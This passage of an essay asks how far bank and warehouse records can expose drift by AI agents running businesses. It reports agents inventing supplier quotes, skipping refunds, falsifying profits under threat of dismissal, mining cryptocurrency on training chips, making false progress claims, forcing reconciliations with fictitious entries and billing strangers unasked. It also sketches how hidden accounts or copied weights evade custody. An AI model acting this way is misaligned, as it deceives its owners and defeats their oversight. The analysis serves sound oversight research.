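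Misconduct also occurs when business is good. Opus 5.5 invented its $1.00 soda price on the sixth day of a run, long before a year of trading could have put it under much pressure. A falling balance is a reasonable prompt for an owner to look more closely at an agent's conduct, but the owner still has reason to check it while the balance is rising.

Pressure can also lead an agent to falsify its reports, and in that case a bank's record is much more useful. *Survive at All Costs*, a 2026 paper, put four models in charge of a company's financial reporting and told them they would be dismissed after repeated losses. All four reported correctly for the two profitable years. Three years of losses followed, and the paper concludes that models under such pressure can take malicious actions to survive. An agent that reports an invented profit has to explain why the cash isn't in the bank, although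 it could claim that customers haven't paid yet.

### Objections to the simulations

No real customer lost money in Vending-Bench, and some models seem to have detected this. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were part of the simulation. Models might treat real customers better, so these results are poor evidence of how often AI-run shops would cheat. Harvard (2026) reports a related study of 20 models by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, with Andon Labs. Soltes called the misconduct deliberate and aimed at maximizing profit, but a model can act deliberately in what it treats as a simulation with nothing at stake.

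The instructions can also be criticized. If only the bank balance counts, ignoring a refund is a sensible way to raise it, and in one run Opus 5 reasoned that it would face no clear penalty for ignoring one. The arena also had a channel for reporting problems to management, but according to TechRepublic, every message got the same automatic reply and no one intervened. The same model might behave better for an owner who set limits and answered complaints.

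Yet an instruction to make money is common. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) found misaligned behaviour in response to a standard business instruction, without any adversarial set-up. GPT-6 Astra did not lie under the Vending-Bench instructions, so they don't force a model to lie.

These objections weaken predictions about how real firms will behave much more than they weaken the point about custody. A real bank adds up deposits and payments just as the simulated one does. If a real agent won a discount with an invented quote, its owner would see the same balance as if the agent had won that discount honestly.

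### What a fuller record would reveal

A custodian can provide more than a total. Refunds are a good place to start because they leave a record. An owner could divide refunds by sales and compare the result with that of similar businesses. In the arena, GPT-5.6 Sol paid about 77 times as much in refunds as Opus 5, a difference worth asking about even if one operator sold better goods. For card sales, the owner would need the payment processor's record, which also lists chargebacks, the refunds customers get through their card issuer. Few refunds and many chargebacks would suggest that the shop is ignoring complaints.

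Detecting goods that nobody paid for requires a second record besides the bank's. If a supplier mistakenly ships 200 cans twice and charges for them once, the bank's record shows one correct payment. A warehouse keeper would count 400 cans, and the owner could find the extra 200 by matching deliveries to payments. The simulation already has the data for this, because deliveries enter the storage inventory automatically. A mismatch doesn't prove wrongdoing, since the supplier may have sent free samples or be slow to invoice. But it would lead the owner to ask the supplier, which Grok 4.7's policy of keeping quiet was meant to avoid.

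The names of payers can help show how assets were acquired when an agent finds a new source of income. For example, if a vending business suddenly receives transfers from a crypto exchange, it would need to explain them. Names help less when the money comes through a processor that combines many sales, or when the payer is an ordinary customer who paid a fixed price.

None of these checks would catch invented quotes. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and sent them to a new supplier as its previous distributor's prices. The owner could have caught this by comparing the email with the old invoices, but the new supplier didn't have them. The supplier also couldn't easily have called the distributor, which the email said had just closed because its owner had retired.

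## Can custody show whether assets are spent for the principals' purposes?

A custodian usually knows more about money going out than about money coming in, because the organization has to tell it whom to pay. An owner can see from a bank statement where the money went. But the statement doesn't show why the organization made the payments, and the bank seldom has to ask.

### One payment, from order to settlement

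In the earlier example, a manager ordered a bank to pay $40,000 to Northgate Supplies. Suppose now that the manager is an AI agent running three cafés, and that the money buys ovens. The bank handles the order in roughly this way:

1. It checks that the order came with valid credentials, and that those credentials can authorize $40,000 without a second approval.
2. It checks that the order is complete and that the account number has a valid format.
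3. It checks that the account contains enough money.
4. It compares Northgate's name with sanctions lists, and its software looks for patterns typical of fraud.
5. It takes the money from the cafés' account and sends it to Northgate's bank, which credits Northgate.
6. It adds the payee, amount and date to the next statement.

Northgate is a real supplier, charges a fair price and delivers the ovens. An inspector could find them in a warehouse and confirm that the firm owns them outright. But the owners wanted three cafés, and the agent is equipping a wholesale bakery because it has calculated that a bakery would earn more. Nobody has stolen anything or written a false record. An owner who reads the statement may not question this payment, since cafés buy ovens. In the example of four firms with the same bank balance, a hundred payments like this one would be enough to account for the $4 million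 that Firm D spent on things its owners never approved.

### The duty to pay without asking why

The law does not ordinarily expect a bank to question spending on the ovens. *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (Lord Leggatt, 2023), a unanimous UK Supreme Court judgment, sets out the English position. Criminals posing as investigators had persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to move their savings to "safe accounts". She went to a Barclays branch twice in March 2018 and ordered payments of £400,000 and £300,000 to two companies in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays telephoned her before each payment, and she confirmed both. She later argued that the bank should have refused to pay because it had reason to suspect fraud.

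The court rejected the argument. A bank has a strict duty to carry out its customer's valid orders promptly, and the customer decides whether a payment is wise. Leggatt quotes a judge who wrote of the banker in 1852 that "he is not to inquire for what purpose monies are drawn out". Judges have made exceptions for unlawful payments, such as those that would launder the proceeds of crime. But a bank that refuses to pay on a mistaken suspicion can be liable to its customer. The New Zealand bank Westpac held back a payment because it believed that paying would assist a breach of trust. The country's Supreme Court held in 2011 that even a reasonable belief was no defence, because Westpac could not show any actual wrongdoing.

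Philipp gave the order herself, about her own money. An organization has to act through other people, and the law treats their orders differently from an owner's. A company's signatory is its agent, with authority to act only honestly and in the company's interests. Leggatt illustrates this limit with Lord Terrington, a solicitor who managed Sir Harold Reckitt's affairs while Reckitt was abroad. Reckitt had told his bank that Terrington's power to sign cheques applied "without restriction". Terrington used a cheque on Reckitt's account to buy himself a Rolls-Royce from a dealer.

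Terrington bought himself a car with Reckitt's money. The dealer was genuine, the car existed, and the cheque carried an authorized signature. In 1929 the House of Lords held that Terrington had no authority for the purchase because the car was for himself, and Reckitt won his claim against the dealer. Reckitt's bank could have recorded the payment perfectly, but its record did not show whom the car was for.

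### When a bank has to stop and ask

Banks could hardly operate if they had to pay for every misuse of a signature. The law therefore lets a bank rely on what its customer has told it about who may sign, unless it has reasonable grounds to believe that the signatory is trying to defraud the customer. It then has to hold the payment until it has checked that the customer really authorized it. Lawyers call this the Quincecare duty, after a company whose chairman made off with money it had borrowed to buy four chemist's shops. (The bank won that case, because nothing had given it cause to doubt him.)

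English judges have set a fairly high threshold for when a bank must make inquiries. Unease alone is not enough, and a bank need not play "amateur detective". In a case about a solicitor who gambled with his firm's client account, one appeal judge asked whether a reasonable banker would have seen a serious possibility of fraud, even if fraud was not the most likely explanation. *Tacking fraud* (Bergson, 2026) argues that a bank has no duty to investigate until something it knows calls for an explanation. Bergson was one of Barclays' barristers in the Philipp case, so he is not neutral, but the rulings he cites support him. They include a 2025 Court of Appeal decision that rejected a general duty to make inquiries before relying on an agent's apparent authority.

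The threshold also has a practical justification. Suppose signatories misuse their authority in 10 of every million payments, and a bank's checks catch all 10 but also stop one in a thousand honest payments. For every million payments, the bank would stop about 1,010, and 99% of those would be honest. These rates are invented, but misuse is rare enough among ordinary payments that almost any general check would mostly delay honest customers.

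### Singularis and its sole owner

The bank lost in *Singularis Holdings Ltd v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd* (Lady Hale, 2019), where the warning signs were unusually plain. Singularis was a Cayman Islands company that managed the personal assets of a Saudi businessman, Maan Al Sanea. He was its only shareholder, as well as its chairman, president and treasurer. The six other directors were all reputable but had no influence on how he ran it. Daiwa, an investment bank and broker, had lent Singularis money to buy shares. After the shares were sold in June 2009 and Singularis made a further deposit, Daiwa held about $204 million in cash for the company.

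Over the next six weeks, with Al Sanea's approval, Singularis ordered Daiwa to make eight payments that emptied the account. Five went to a hospital company in his business group, and three went to, or for the benefit of, the group's aviation companies. He had the authority to give such orders, and Daiwa carried them out. By September a court had ordered the winding up of Singularis, which could not pay its creditors.

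The trial judge found "many obvious, even glaring, signs" of fraud. Daiwa's staff knew that Al Sanea's group was in dire financial trouble and that Singularis might have other large creditors. They had considered that the agreement to pay the hospital's expenses might be a front, which it was. They handled these payments quite differently from some of the company's other requests. Everyone agreed that somebody should monitor the account closely, but nobody did or checked whether anyone else was doing so.

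The Supreme Court rejected Daiwa's argument that Al Sanea effectively was Singularis and that the company had therefore defrauded itself. A company is a separate legal person, and even its sole shareholder can steal from it. Because Singularis was close to insolvency, Al Sanea had a duty as a director to act in the interests of its creditors, so his approval as owner could not make the payments proper. Hale added that if a court treated the signatory's fraud as the company's own, Daiwa's duty to guard against fraudulent instructions would be worthless in the cases where companies need it most. Daiwa remained liable for 75% of the $204.5 million paid out, or about $153 million before any recoveries from other parties. The trial judge had deducted the other 25% for the fault of Al Sanea and the inactive directors.

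Daiwa's record of the account listed eight correctly authorized transfers to real companies. The grounds for suspicion came mostly from what Daiwa's staff knew about the man and his business group. A custodian that knew less about its customer might have had no duty to stop the same payments. An outsider with only the statement would have needed to find out who owned the hospital to suspect fraud.

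The judgment also came ten years after the money left, and it helped the creditors only because Singularis's liquidators sued in the company's name. A bank owes this duty to its customer, the organization, not to the people the organization serves. In 2022 the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from several smaller jurisdictions, refused to extend the duty to the beneficial owner of money in a customer's account.

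### When the signatory is an AI system

None of these rulings is about an order from an AI system, and it is unclear how a court would treat one. It might regard the AI as a tool and its orders as the company's own. The bank would then have to make the payment, as Barclays had to make the payments Fiona Philipp ordered. Or the court might apply the rules for human signatories, and the bank would have to stop when it saw signs of fraud.

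Neither approach would catch most drift. The Quincecare duty concerns dishonesty, and an agent that buys bakery ovens because it has misjudged what its owners want isn't defrauding anyone. The usual warning signs would also be missing. Al Sanea sent money to his own companies when his group was in trouble, and Terrington paid for his own car. An AI agent doesn't normally have companies or personal bills of its own. If it spends money on things its owners don't want, the money will probably go to unrelated suppliers in ordinary amounts.

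Checking with the signatory may not help either. Barclays telephoned Philipp twice, and she firmly confirmed the payment both times because she still held the false belief that had led her to order it. If a bank sends its query to an AI agent, the same system that ordered the payment will confirm it within seconds. To be useful, the query has to reach a human owner or director, but a firm whose agent makes hundreds of payments a week may have no one who knows what each payment was for.

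Some payment firms may have nobody checking the payment orders they carry out. In *Moorwand Ltd v Gareth Anthony Hamblin & Ors*, Lord Justice Foxton (2026) describes how fraudsters used a stolen identity to set up a company called RND Global and opened accounts for it at Moorwand, an electronic money firm. They told Moorwand that RND was a marketing consultancy. A married couple, the Hamblins, paid £160,000 into one of the accounts for an investment that did not exist. Most of the money left the account within ten days, including £34,500 to a luxury watch dealer and larger sums for Bitcoin.

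An expert told the court that these payments did not fit the business RND had described and should have made Moorwand suspect money laundering. But he did not think they were signs of an attempt to steal from RND, Moorwand's customer, and the trial judge found that the duty to stop and ask had never arisen. A higher judge reversed that decision, but the Court of Appeal restored it in July 2026. An owner reading RND's statement would surely have asked why a marketing consultancy needed the watches, but the law didn't require Moorwand to ask on an owner's behalf.

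The Court of Appeal left open whether and how the duty applies to orders that a payment firm processes without human intervention, according to CMS's *Moorwand Ltd v Hamblin & Ors*. That question concerns automation at the payment firm, but the firm's customer could easily be an AI-run business, with an AI agent sending orders to software that executes them. A court would then have to decide what it means for such a payment firm to have reason for suspicion. Few small firms could afford to litigate that question. CMS notes that the parties spent around £1 million on a dispute over slightly less than £160,000.

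### A custodian that also checks the rules

A bank and its customer can agree by contract that the bank will do more, and European investment funds must have a custodian that does. The EU's 2011 directive on alternative investment fund managers, which covers hedge funds, private equity and property funds among others, requires each fund to have a depositary. This is usually a bank and cannot be the fund's manager. Its main duties under Article 21 are to monitor the fund's cash (paragraph 7), keep the fund's securities and verify that the fund owns its other assets (paragraph 8), and check that the manager follows the fund's rules (paragraph 9).

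| Question about a fund | Does a bank that only holds the assets check it? | Does an EU depositary check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone with authority give this order? | Yes | Yes |
| Did investors' money reach an account in the proper name? | No | Yes |
| Does the fund own assets kept elsewhere, such as a building? | No | Yes, from documents |
| Does the order break the law or the fund's own rules? | Only some laws, such as sanctions | Yes |
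| Does the manager price the fund's units by the required method? | No | Yes |
| Is the investment a good idea? | No | No |

Monitoring cash is the closest custody comes to checking purpose. The detailed EU rules require the depositary to have procedures for identifying, at the end of each day, significant cash flows that could be inconsistent with the fund's operations. If Singularis had been such a fund, its depositary would have had to ask why a vehicle for holding investments was paying a hospital's expenses, even without signs of fraud. Spending on the ovens would be harder to catch, because it is consistent with running cafés.

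Verifying ownership also has limits. The depositary may rely on documents from the manager, along with outside evidence where it is available, so for a private company's shares it can face the same risk of forgery as an auditor. Its check on an order is limited by the rule it applies. If a fund's rules allow up to 10% of its money in unlisted companies, the depositary can stop the manager from exceeding that limit, but it has no power to object that the companies within it are bad ones.

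### Woodford Equity Income

Neil Woodford was probably Britain's best-known fund manager when he launched the Woodford Equity Income Fund in 2014. The fund's stated aim was income and growth, mainly from companies listed in the UK, and investors could ask for their money back on any working day. At its peak in 2017 it held over £10 billion. It came under a different EU directive because it was a retail fund, but by then that directive gave its depositary, Northern Trust, much the same duties. A separate company, Link Fund Solutions, was formally responsible for the fund and had delegated the choice of investments to Woodford's firm.

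Woodford also bought stakes in young companies that had no stock market listing and paid no dividends. One of them, Industrial Heat, was researching cold fusion. The rules for retail funds capped unlisted holdings at 10%, which is a clear limit that a depositary can test. But the percentage can rise even if the manager buys nothing. If a fund is worth V, holds unlisted shares worth U and sells listed shares to repay investors an amount W, its unlisted share becomes

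U / (V − W)

A £10 billion fund that holds £800 million of unlisted shares has 8% of its assets in them. If investors withdraw £4 billion and the fund keeps those shares, they make up about 13% of what remains. Something similar happened to Woodford's fund as investors left, and it went over the limit twice in early 2018.

Several of the unlisted companies then listed their shares on a small exchange in Guernsey. The shares hardly traded there, and selling a large stake was about as difficult as before. But listed shares did not count towards the 10% limit, so the fund's position had improved under the rule as written, although little had changed for an investor who wanted to withdraw money.

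In June 2019 Kent County Council asked for about £250 million back, and Link suspended withdrawals from the fund, then worth around £3.7 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority later found that the manager could have sold only 8% of the fund's assets within seven days, although investors were entitled to their money within four. In August 2025 the regulator decided to fine Woodford £5.9 million and his firm £40 million for how they managed the fund's liquidity. Both took the decision to a tribunal.

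Safekeeping did not fail here, since the shares existed, the fund owned them, and Northern Trust was independent of Woodford. But a depositary has to compare the holdings with the fund's written rules, and those rules did not fully express what investors wanted, an income fund they could leave when they liked. Closer supervision by Link, which was responsible for ensuring that the fund could meet withdrawals, could have helped, and so might a stricter reading of "listed". Either would have required a judgement about what the rule was for, which goes well beyond confirming that an asset exists.

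The owners of an AI-run firm can expect the same difficulty if they write spending rules for a custodian to enforce. A limit of $50,000 per payment would allow the purchase of the ovens, and so would a rule permitting only café equipment.

### Equipment that never moves

An asset's location and its use need separate records. A delivery van can be in its owner's yard every morning and still be used by someone else every night. A daily count of vans would not detect this, but odometer readings might. The difference between location and use matters more for computers than for vans, because one computer can switch between jobs thousands of times a day without anyone touching it.

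An AI agent has already diverted equipment in this way. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an AI agent for programming and similar work, on servers at Alibaba Cloud. During training, the agent used some of the graphics processors (GPUs) to mine cryptocurrency, which was neither part of its tasks nor needed to complete them. The mining took computing power from training and raised costs.

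The developers learned of it from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not from the training results. Early one morning, the firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the times of the alerts with its own system records and the logs of the agent's actions. The suspicious traffic occurred when the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the activity itself.

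Activity records revealed the diversion. *Let It Flow* does not mention an inventory of the chips, but one probably would not have helped, because the agent changed what the chips were doing without moving them. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips, which provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. An agent that diverts 3% of those hours takes 21,600 chip-hours, as much as 30 chips running day and night. An inspector would still count 1,000 chips at the start and end of the month. The electricity bill might not reveal the diversion either, because a busy chip can draw similar power whichever job it is doing.

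If the agent had rented extra computing power for its mining, the same loss would be more likely to appear on a bank statement, because there would be a bill to pay. An agent that uses equipment the organization already has can spend its principals' resources without making any payment.

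## Which kinds of drift in an AI-run organization would custody catch?

ROME mined cryptocurrency on chips that Alibaba Cloud already had. If it had needed a thousand more, someone would have had to pay for them. Most large projects need equipment, stock, premises or staff, all of which cost money. An AI agent that drifts towards a large project of its own will therefore usually have to make payments through a bank, which keeps a record that the agent can't edit.

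The strongest argument for custody is that diverting a company to a new project takes money, and this argument gets stronger as the project grows. A company that normally spends $200,000 a month can't put $1 million into something else without five months' worth of spending leaving its account. It could forge the statements, as Parmalat did, or disguise the payments, but either takes preparation.

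Parmalat's managers had a forged document ready for their auditors. AI agents have often made false reports without any such preparation, as Claude did when it made up an account for its office shop. Custody may therefore work better against an agent's careless inventions than against a determined human fraudster.

### Comparing reports with an outside record

Five kinds of drift can make an organization's reports differ from the records of its bank or warehouse. Each difference can also have an innocent explanation.

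| Drift | The organization's report | The outside record | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented assets | $10 million at a bank | No such account, or a smaller balance | The money is at another bank |
| Transfers to unapproved payees | Ordinary running costs | Payments to a firm the owners don't know | The firm is a new supplier |
| Overstated results | $50,000 of sales this month | $20,000 received from customers | Customers haven't paid yet |
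| Purchases that never happened | An order for 500 mugs | No payment to a mug supplier and no mugs in the warehouse | The bill isn't due and the delivery is late |
| Spending far above plan | Costs within budget | Twice the budgeted withdrawals | A yearly insurance bill came due |

An invented bank balance is the easiest to expose, since the bank can settle the matter in one reply. Overstated sales take longer. Leaving aside refunds and taxes,

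reported sales = cash received from customers + increase in what customers owe

If an agent reports $50,000 of sales but only $20,000 has arrived, it has to claim that customers owe the other $30,000. If it does this every month, customers will supposedly owe $360,000 after a year, which is eighteen times what they actually pay each month. The bank can't prove these debts are false, but the owner can ask for the customers' names and write to them.

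Overspending is easy to miss if the owner looks only at the closing balance. Suppose a shop starts the month with $80,000 and plans to take in $15,000 and spend $30,000, leaving $65,000. It actually takes in $30,000 and spends $45,000, which also leaves $65,000. The owner needs the list of transactions to see that spending was 50% above plan.

Software can compare every payee on that list with a list of approved suppliers. This would catch a transfer to an unapproved payee, but not the café agent's purchase of bakery ovens if the owners had approved Northgate as a supplier.

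### Andon Market

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop that the AI agent Luna manages, opened in April 2026. Andon Labs' staff opened its bank account and still approve large purchases, according to NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*. They also set a spending cap of about $100,000. Such a cap can stop a payment if the bank or card issuer enforces it, but if it exists only in Luna's instructions, the bank will just record the overspending.

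Luna chose the stock, haggled with suppliers and paid with a company card. It also signed the shop up for internet service from AT&T, a security system from ADT, and rubbish collection. An owner who hadn't heard about any of these contracts could have found them on the card or bank statements once the bills were paid.

The rent is about $7,500 a month, and Luna spent about $15,000 on stock, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. If both came out of the $100,000, the remainder would cover about eleven months' rent and nothing else. But the shop's account may not show all its costs. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the two shop workers, so their wages may come from a different account. At the same rent, the three-year lease commits the tenant to about $270,000, but the bank's record covers only the months already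 paid.

The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes the shop's candles, in every shape, size and smell, and its four copies of a book about mushrooms. A bank might record an ordinary payment to a candle wholesaler, but anyone who walked into the shop could see that it had too many candles.

*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays Andon Labs' account that Mona, the agent that runs the company's café there, ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. Both orders would look to a bank like a café buying food. The baristas, who handled the goods, recognized the mistakes and put Mona's odd purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

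Goods can also leave without a payment. Luna let its first customer take a sweatshirt worth around $70 after he said he might make a video about the shop. The bank would have no record of the gift, but a stock count would show that a sweatshirt was missing.

### Luna's false statements

Luna also made false statements about its work, and a payment record would have helped check only some of them. Before the opening, it told NBC News by telephone that it had ordered tea from a particular vendor. The shop doesn't sell tea, and Luna withdrew the claim by email a few minutes later. If it hadn't, an owner could have looked for a payment to the vendor. A missing payment would have been weak evidence against the claim on the day of the call, but much stronger evidence once the bill should have been paid.

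Luna then wrote that its work included "signing the lease", although a human had signed it. The bank could not have contradicted this, because the rent goes to the same landlord whoever signs. The owner would have to check the signature on the lease.

Blockchain News' *Luna AI Runs A Retail Store*, citing the newsletter The Rundown AI, reports that Luna applied for a line of credit without human approval. An application moves no money, so unless the shop's own bank was the lender, the first trace in the account might be the borrowed money arriving. By then the owners would have a debt they had never agreed to. The same report mentions $700 spent on prints of Luna's own AI-generated art. That would be much easier to catch because the payment has a date, an amount and a payee.

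The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, lists false statements, surveillance of employees, and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. Luna, the AI manager, was looking for a painter to work in San Francisco and probably had trouble choosing the country from a menu. If the hire had gone through, a payment to Afghanistan for that work would have been hard to overlook. The surveillance used still images from a security camera already in the shop, so it required no new payment.

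Luna's claims about sales are easier to test. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the AI manager's name, claimed after 13 days that revenue was growing. The shop takes card payments, so the owners could check this by adding up the card processor's records for each week. They would have to do this themselves, because the post says the AI manager controls the bank account, purchasing, inventory and sales data. The post also mentions consignment deals with local artists, who normally own their goods until someone buys them, so counting everything on the shelves would overstate what the shop owns.

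### HurumoAI

*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed almost entirely with AI agents to test what they could do. Ratliff wrote in Wired in November 2025 that the agent acting as chief technology officer called him with a made-up progress report, claiming that user testing had finished and that the app's performance on mobile phones had improved by 40%. Another agent claimed that the company had raised a seven-figure sum from friends and family.

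Custody would have caught only the second invention, the investment, although both came from the same company and sounded about equally plausible. The bank account would have shown that no such investment had arrived. The bank could not have checked the performance figure. If the company normally paid its testers, missing payments would have been a reason to doubt the report about user testing, but volunteers might have tested the app for free. Ratliff would have had to ask for the test results or try the app himself.

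The agents also wasted money in a way that an outside account did reveal. When Ratliff joked about a company offsite, they began planning one and kept exchanging messages until they had used up $30 of prepaid credit. Tangermann, in *Company Run Almost Entirely by AI-Generated Employees Descends Into Chaos*, quotes Ratliff as writing that they had "basically talked themselves to death". The service stopped when the credit ran out, so the prepayment capped the loss even though nobody was watching.

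### Real accounts, real losses

In Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench), whose fifteen businesses lost $2,742 in total, a bank record would have given the owners an accurate picture of the losses. Andon Labs published the result for each business, which started with $1,000:

| Model | Losses of its five businesses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 |
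| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 |

If an owner had asked for an alert whenever a business lost a quarter of its capital, six of the fifteen businesses would have triggered it, four of them run by Neon. Same Day Funeral Programs, run by Fable, lost the most, at $503. It made two sales totaling $338, so it must have spent about $840 in 77 hours. Fable overspent mainly on advertising, and all twelve sales in the test came through Google Ads, so Google would probably have been high on the owner's list of payees.

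The alert would have been less useful for finding dishonesty. Faisal reports that Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable refused to, calling it "a false statement about identity". Entering a false birth date involves no payment, so the bank has no record of it. An owner who investigated the biggest loss first would have started with a business that Fable ran.

Neon also promised customers things it did not yet have. If a customer pays and the goods never arrive, the owner may later see a refund or a chargeback. But Neon made only one sale, for $128, so there would have been no payment to reverse for promises it made to anyone else.

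A list of transactions can identify who paid a business, which a balance alone can't. Bottleneck Labs tested seven businesses whose combined balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20. Their only revenue was $5 that an agent running on Grok 4.5 had paid itself. If an agent had reported that $5 as a sale, a real deposit would have supported the claim, and the owner would have needed the payer's name to discover that it was false.

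Another agent, running on Qwen 3.8, checked strangers' software for faults without being asked and sent them 50 invoices totalling $12,350. It chose invoices partly because its outgoing email was limited and Stripe would deliver them. If it had recorded all the invoices as sales, its accounts would have shown $12,350 in sales while its bank records showed no customer payments. That gap would have exposed the overstated sales, but the bank records would not have shown that people had been billed for work they never ordered. Some recipients complained about the spam, and Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and cancelled the invoices. Stripe's list of invoices would have revealed the problem sooner if anyone had been reading it.

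Bank records can understate a loss. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which the company put the total loss at $447, but the agent's funds fell by only $99.50, from $350 to $250.50. Most of the cost was computing.

### Who compares the records

None of these gaps reveals anything until someone compares the two sides. Suppose an AI-run shop's books show $52,300 at the end of March, while its bank shows $51,600. A reconciliation might explain the difference as follows:

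| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Balance in the shop's books | $52,300 |
| Payment in the books that the bank hasn't made yet | + $2,000 |
| Card sales in the books that haven't reached the bank | − $1,500 |
| Payments by the bank that the books leave out | − $1,200 |
| Balance at the bank | $51,600 |

The $2,000 and the $1,500 are due to timing and should disappear in April. The $1,200 needs an explanation. It consists of $900 paid to an advertising platform and $300 paid to a firm nobody recognizes. An agent told to make the totals agree could remove the unexplained difference by entering "office supplies, $1,200". The owner would then receive a report that the accounts reconcile, which would be true only of the totals. Someone who matched the entries one by one against the bank's records would find no $1,200 payment for office supplies and two payments missing from the books.

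AI models have done something similar in a test with real accounts. In summer 2025, the company Penrose published AccountingBench, which gave models a year of a software business's financial data, had them close the books each month, and compared their work with a human accountant's. Lee's *AI In Accounting* says each close involved checking the internal books against bank statements and against balances with customers and vendors. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the best models were within 1% of the accountant's results after the first month but got worse as the year went on. Penrose reported that when balances didn't match, some models used transactions that didn't belong there to make them match.

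The bank's figures were correct throughout, but the models used them as a target. The requirement to match the bank may have made the books worse, because an owner who saw a gap would have known something was wrong. A custodian's balance is therefore a poor test of bookkeeping if the bookkeeper can see it in advance and nobody checks the entries that produce the match.

The models in that test are now old. Newer ones are better at accounting, but DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) found no model that scored above 85%. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a failure that matters more here, in which a model correctly identifies a discrepancy early in its work but then omits it from its final entry or contradicts it. An owner who reads only the final entry would not learn that the model had found the problem.

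Some errors can be found without a custodian. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* summarizes FinBalance, a test in which models turn business documents into accounting entries and then into a balance sheet. Leading models often reported balance sheets that didn't match their own entries. Ordinary software can catch this by adding up the entries, but checking whether the payments took place still requires the bank's record.

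Someone outside the organization's control has to do the comparison, or the agent that made the error may also explain it away. The owner can use software for most of the work if the agent can't alter it, unlike the dashboard in the earlier example. For a small firm, matching a month's payments by amount, date and payee might take a few minutes, and only the unmatched ones would need a person's attention.

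A bank that holds users' money in a pooled account can count the cash, but finding a shortfall requires comparing it with a reliable list of what each user is owed. Synapse, an American company that connected financial apps to banks, kept the ledger of what each app's users owned, while the banks held the money in pooled accounts. After Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, a court-appointed trustee estimated that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than the users were owed. Fortune (2025) reported that nearly a year after the bankruptcy, users of the apps Yotta, Juno and Copper were still asking where their money was.

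## Which kinds would it miss, and how far should a clean report reassure?

Synapse's trustee at least knew which banks to ask. The owners of an AI-run firm can check its reports against a bank's records only if they know the account exists, and some kinds of drift don't show up in any account.

### Accounts the owners never knew of

Since April 2026, an AI agent has been able to do most of the work of opening a business bank account through Meow, a San Francisco startup. According to the Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money*, an agent given a single typed instruction can form a company, get its tax number, open an account, issue cards and send payments.

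According to Meow's own announcement, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), an agent can't move money on its own by default, and every payment waits for a person's approval. The customer can loosen this by switching on transfers or card spending and setting limits. The account also has to pass identity checks, so there should be a person behind it. But that person may be an employee who looks after the agent, and the owners may never hear of the account.

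The approval rule also covers only money going out. An agent can use Meow to create and send invoices. Suppose an AI-run firm bills its customers $30,000 a month, and the agent puts the new account's number on $3,000 worth of the invoices. The firm's usual bank will correctly report deposits of $27,000. If the agent leaves the other $3,000 of sales out of the books, the books will match the bank's report, and the owners will see a slightly weak month. They would have a better chance of noticing if the agent had transferred the money from the old account, because the transfer would appear on a statement they read.

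People have long hidden accounts this way. The SEC alleged that Siemens, the German engineering group, made corrupt payments between 2001 and 2007 using slush funds and off-books accounts held at entities outside its consolidated financial statements. Staff wrote payment authorizations on sticky notes and later removed them. An auditor working from the group's own list of accounts would not have known which other banks to write to. Debts to unknown lenders and side agreements escape custody for much the same reason.

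### Copies that leave the original in place

If a thief takes 20 of the 200 gold bars in a vault, the next count reveals the loss, but checking that every file is still present won't reveal that someone copied one, because the original stays where it was.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He stole thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors said he copied the documents into the Apple Notes app and then uploaded them as PDFs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. Google still had every page afterwards, so an inspector with a complete list of its documents could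 have accounted for each one.

The same applies to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and often its developer's most valuable asset. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which someone could copy over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second office connection in a little over two hours. An outside custodian could hold the master file and check its fingerprint every morning without detecting the copying, because copying a file doesn't change its fingerprint.

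A thief who copies a crypto key has to move the coins to profit, and the public ledger records the move. A thief who steals model weights can run them on another company's computers without moving anything the owner holds. The owner still has the file and the legal right to it, but has lost exclusive use of it and perhaps most of its value, which a custodian does not measure.

### Falling quality

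A customer usually pays the same for a service whether it is getting better or worse. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, published an audit of the work Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had done in nearly 7,000 sessions. Fortune (2026) reports Laurenzo's conclusion that the tool had become "lazy", stopping its reasoning early and choosing the easiest fix over the best one. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. A firm on a flat monthly fee would have seen nothing unusual on its bank statement.

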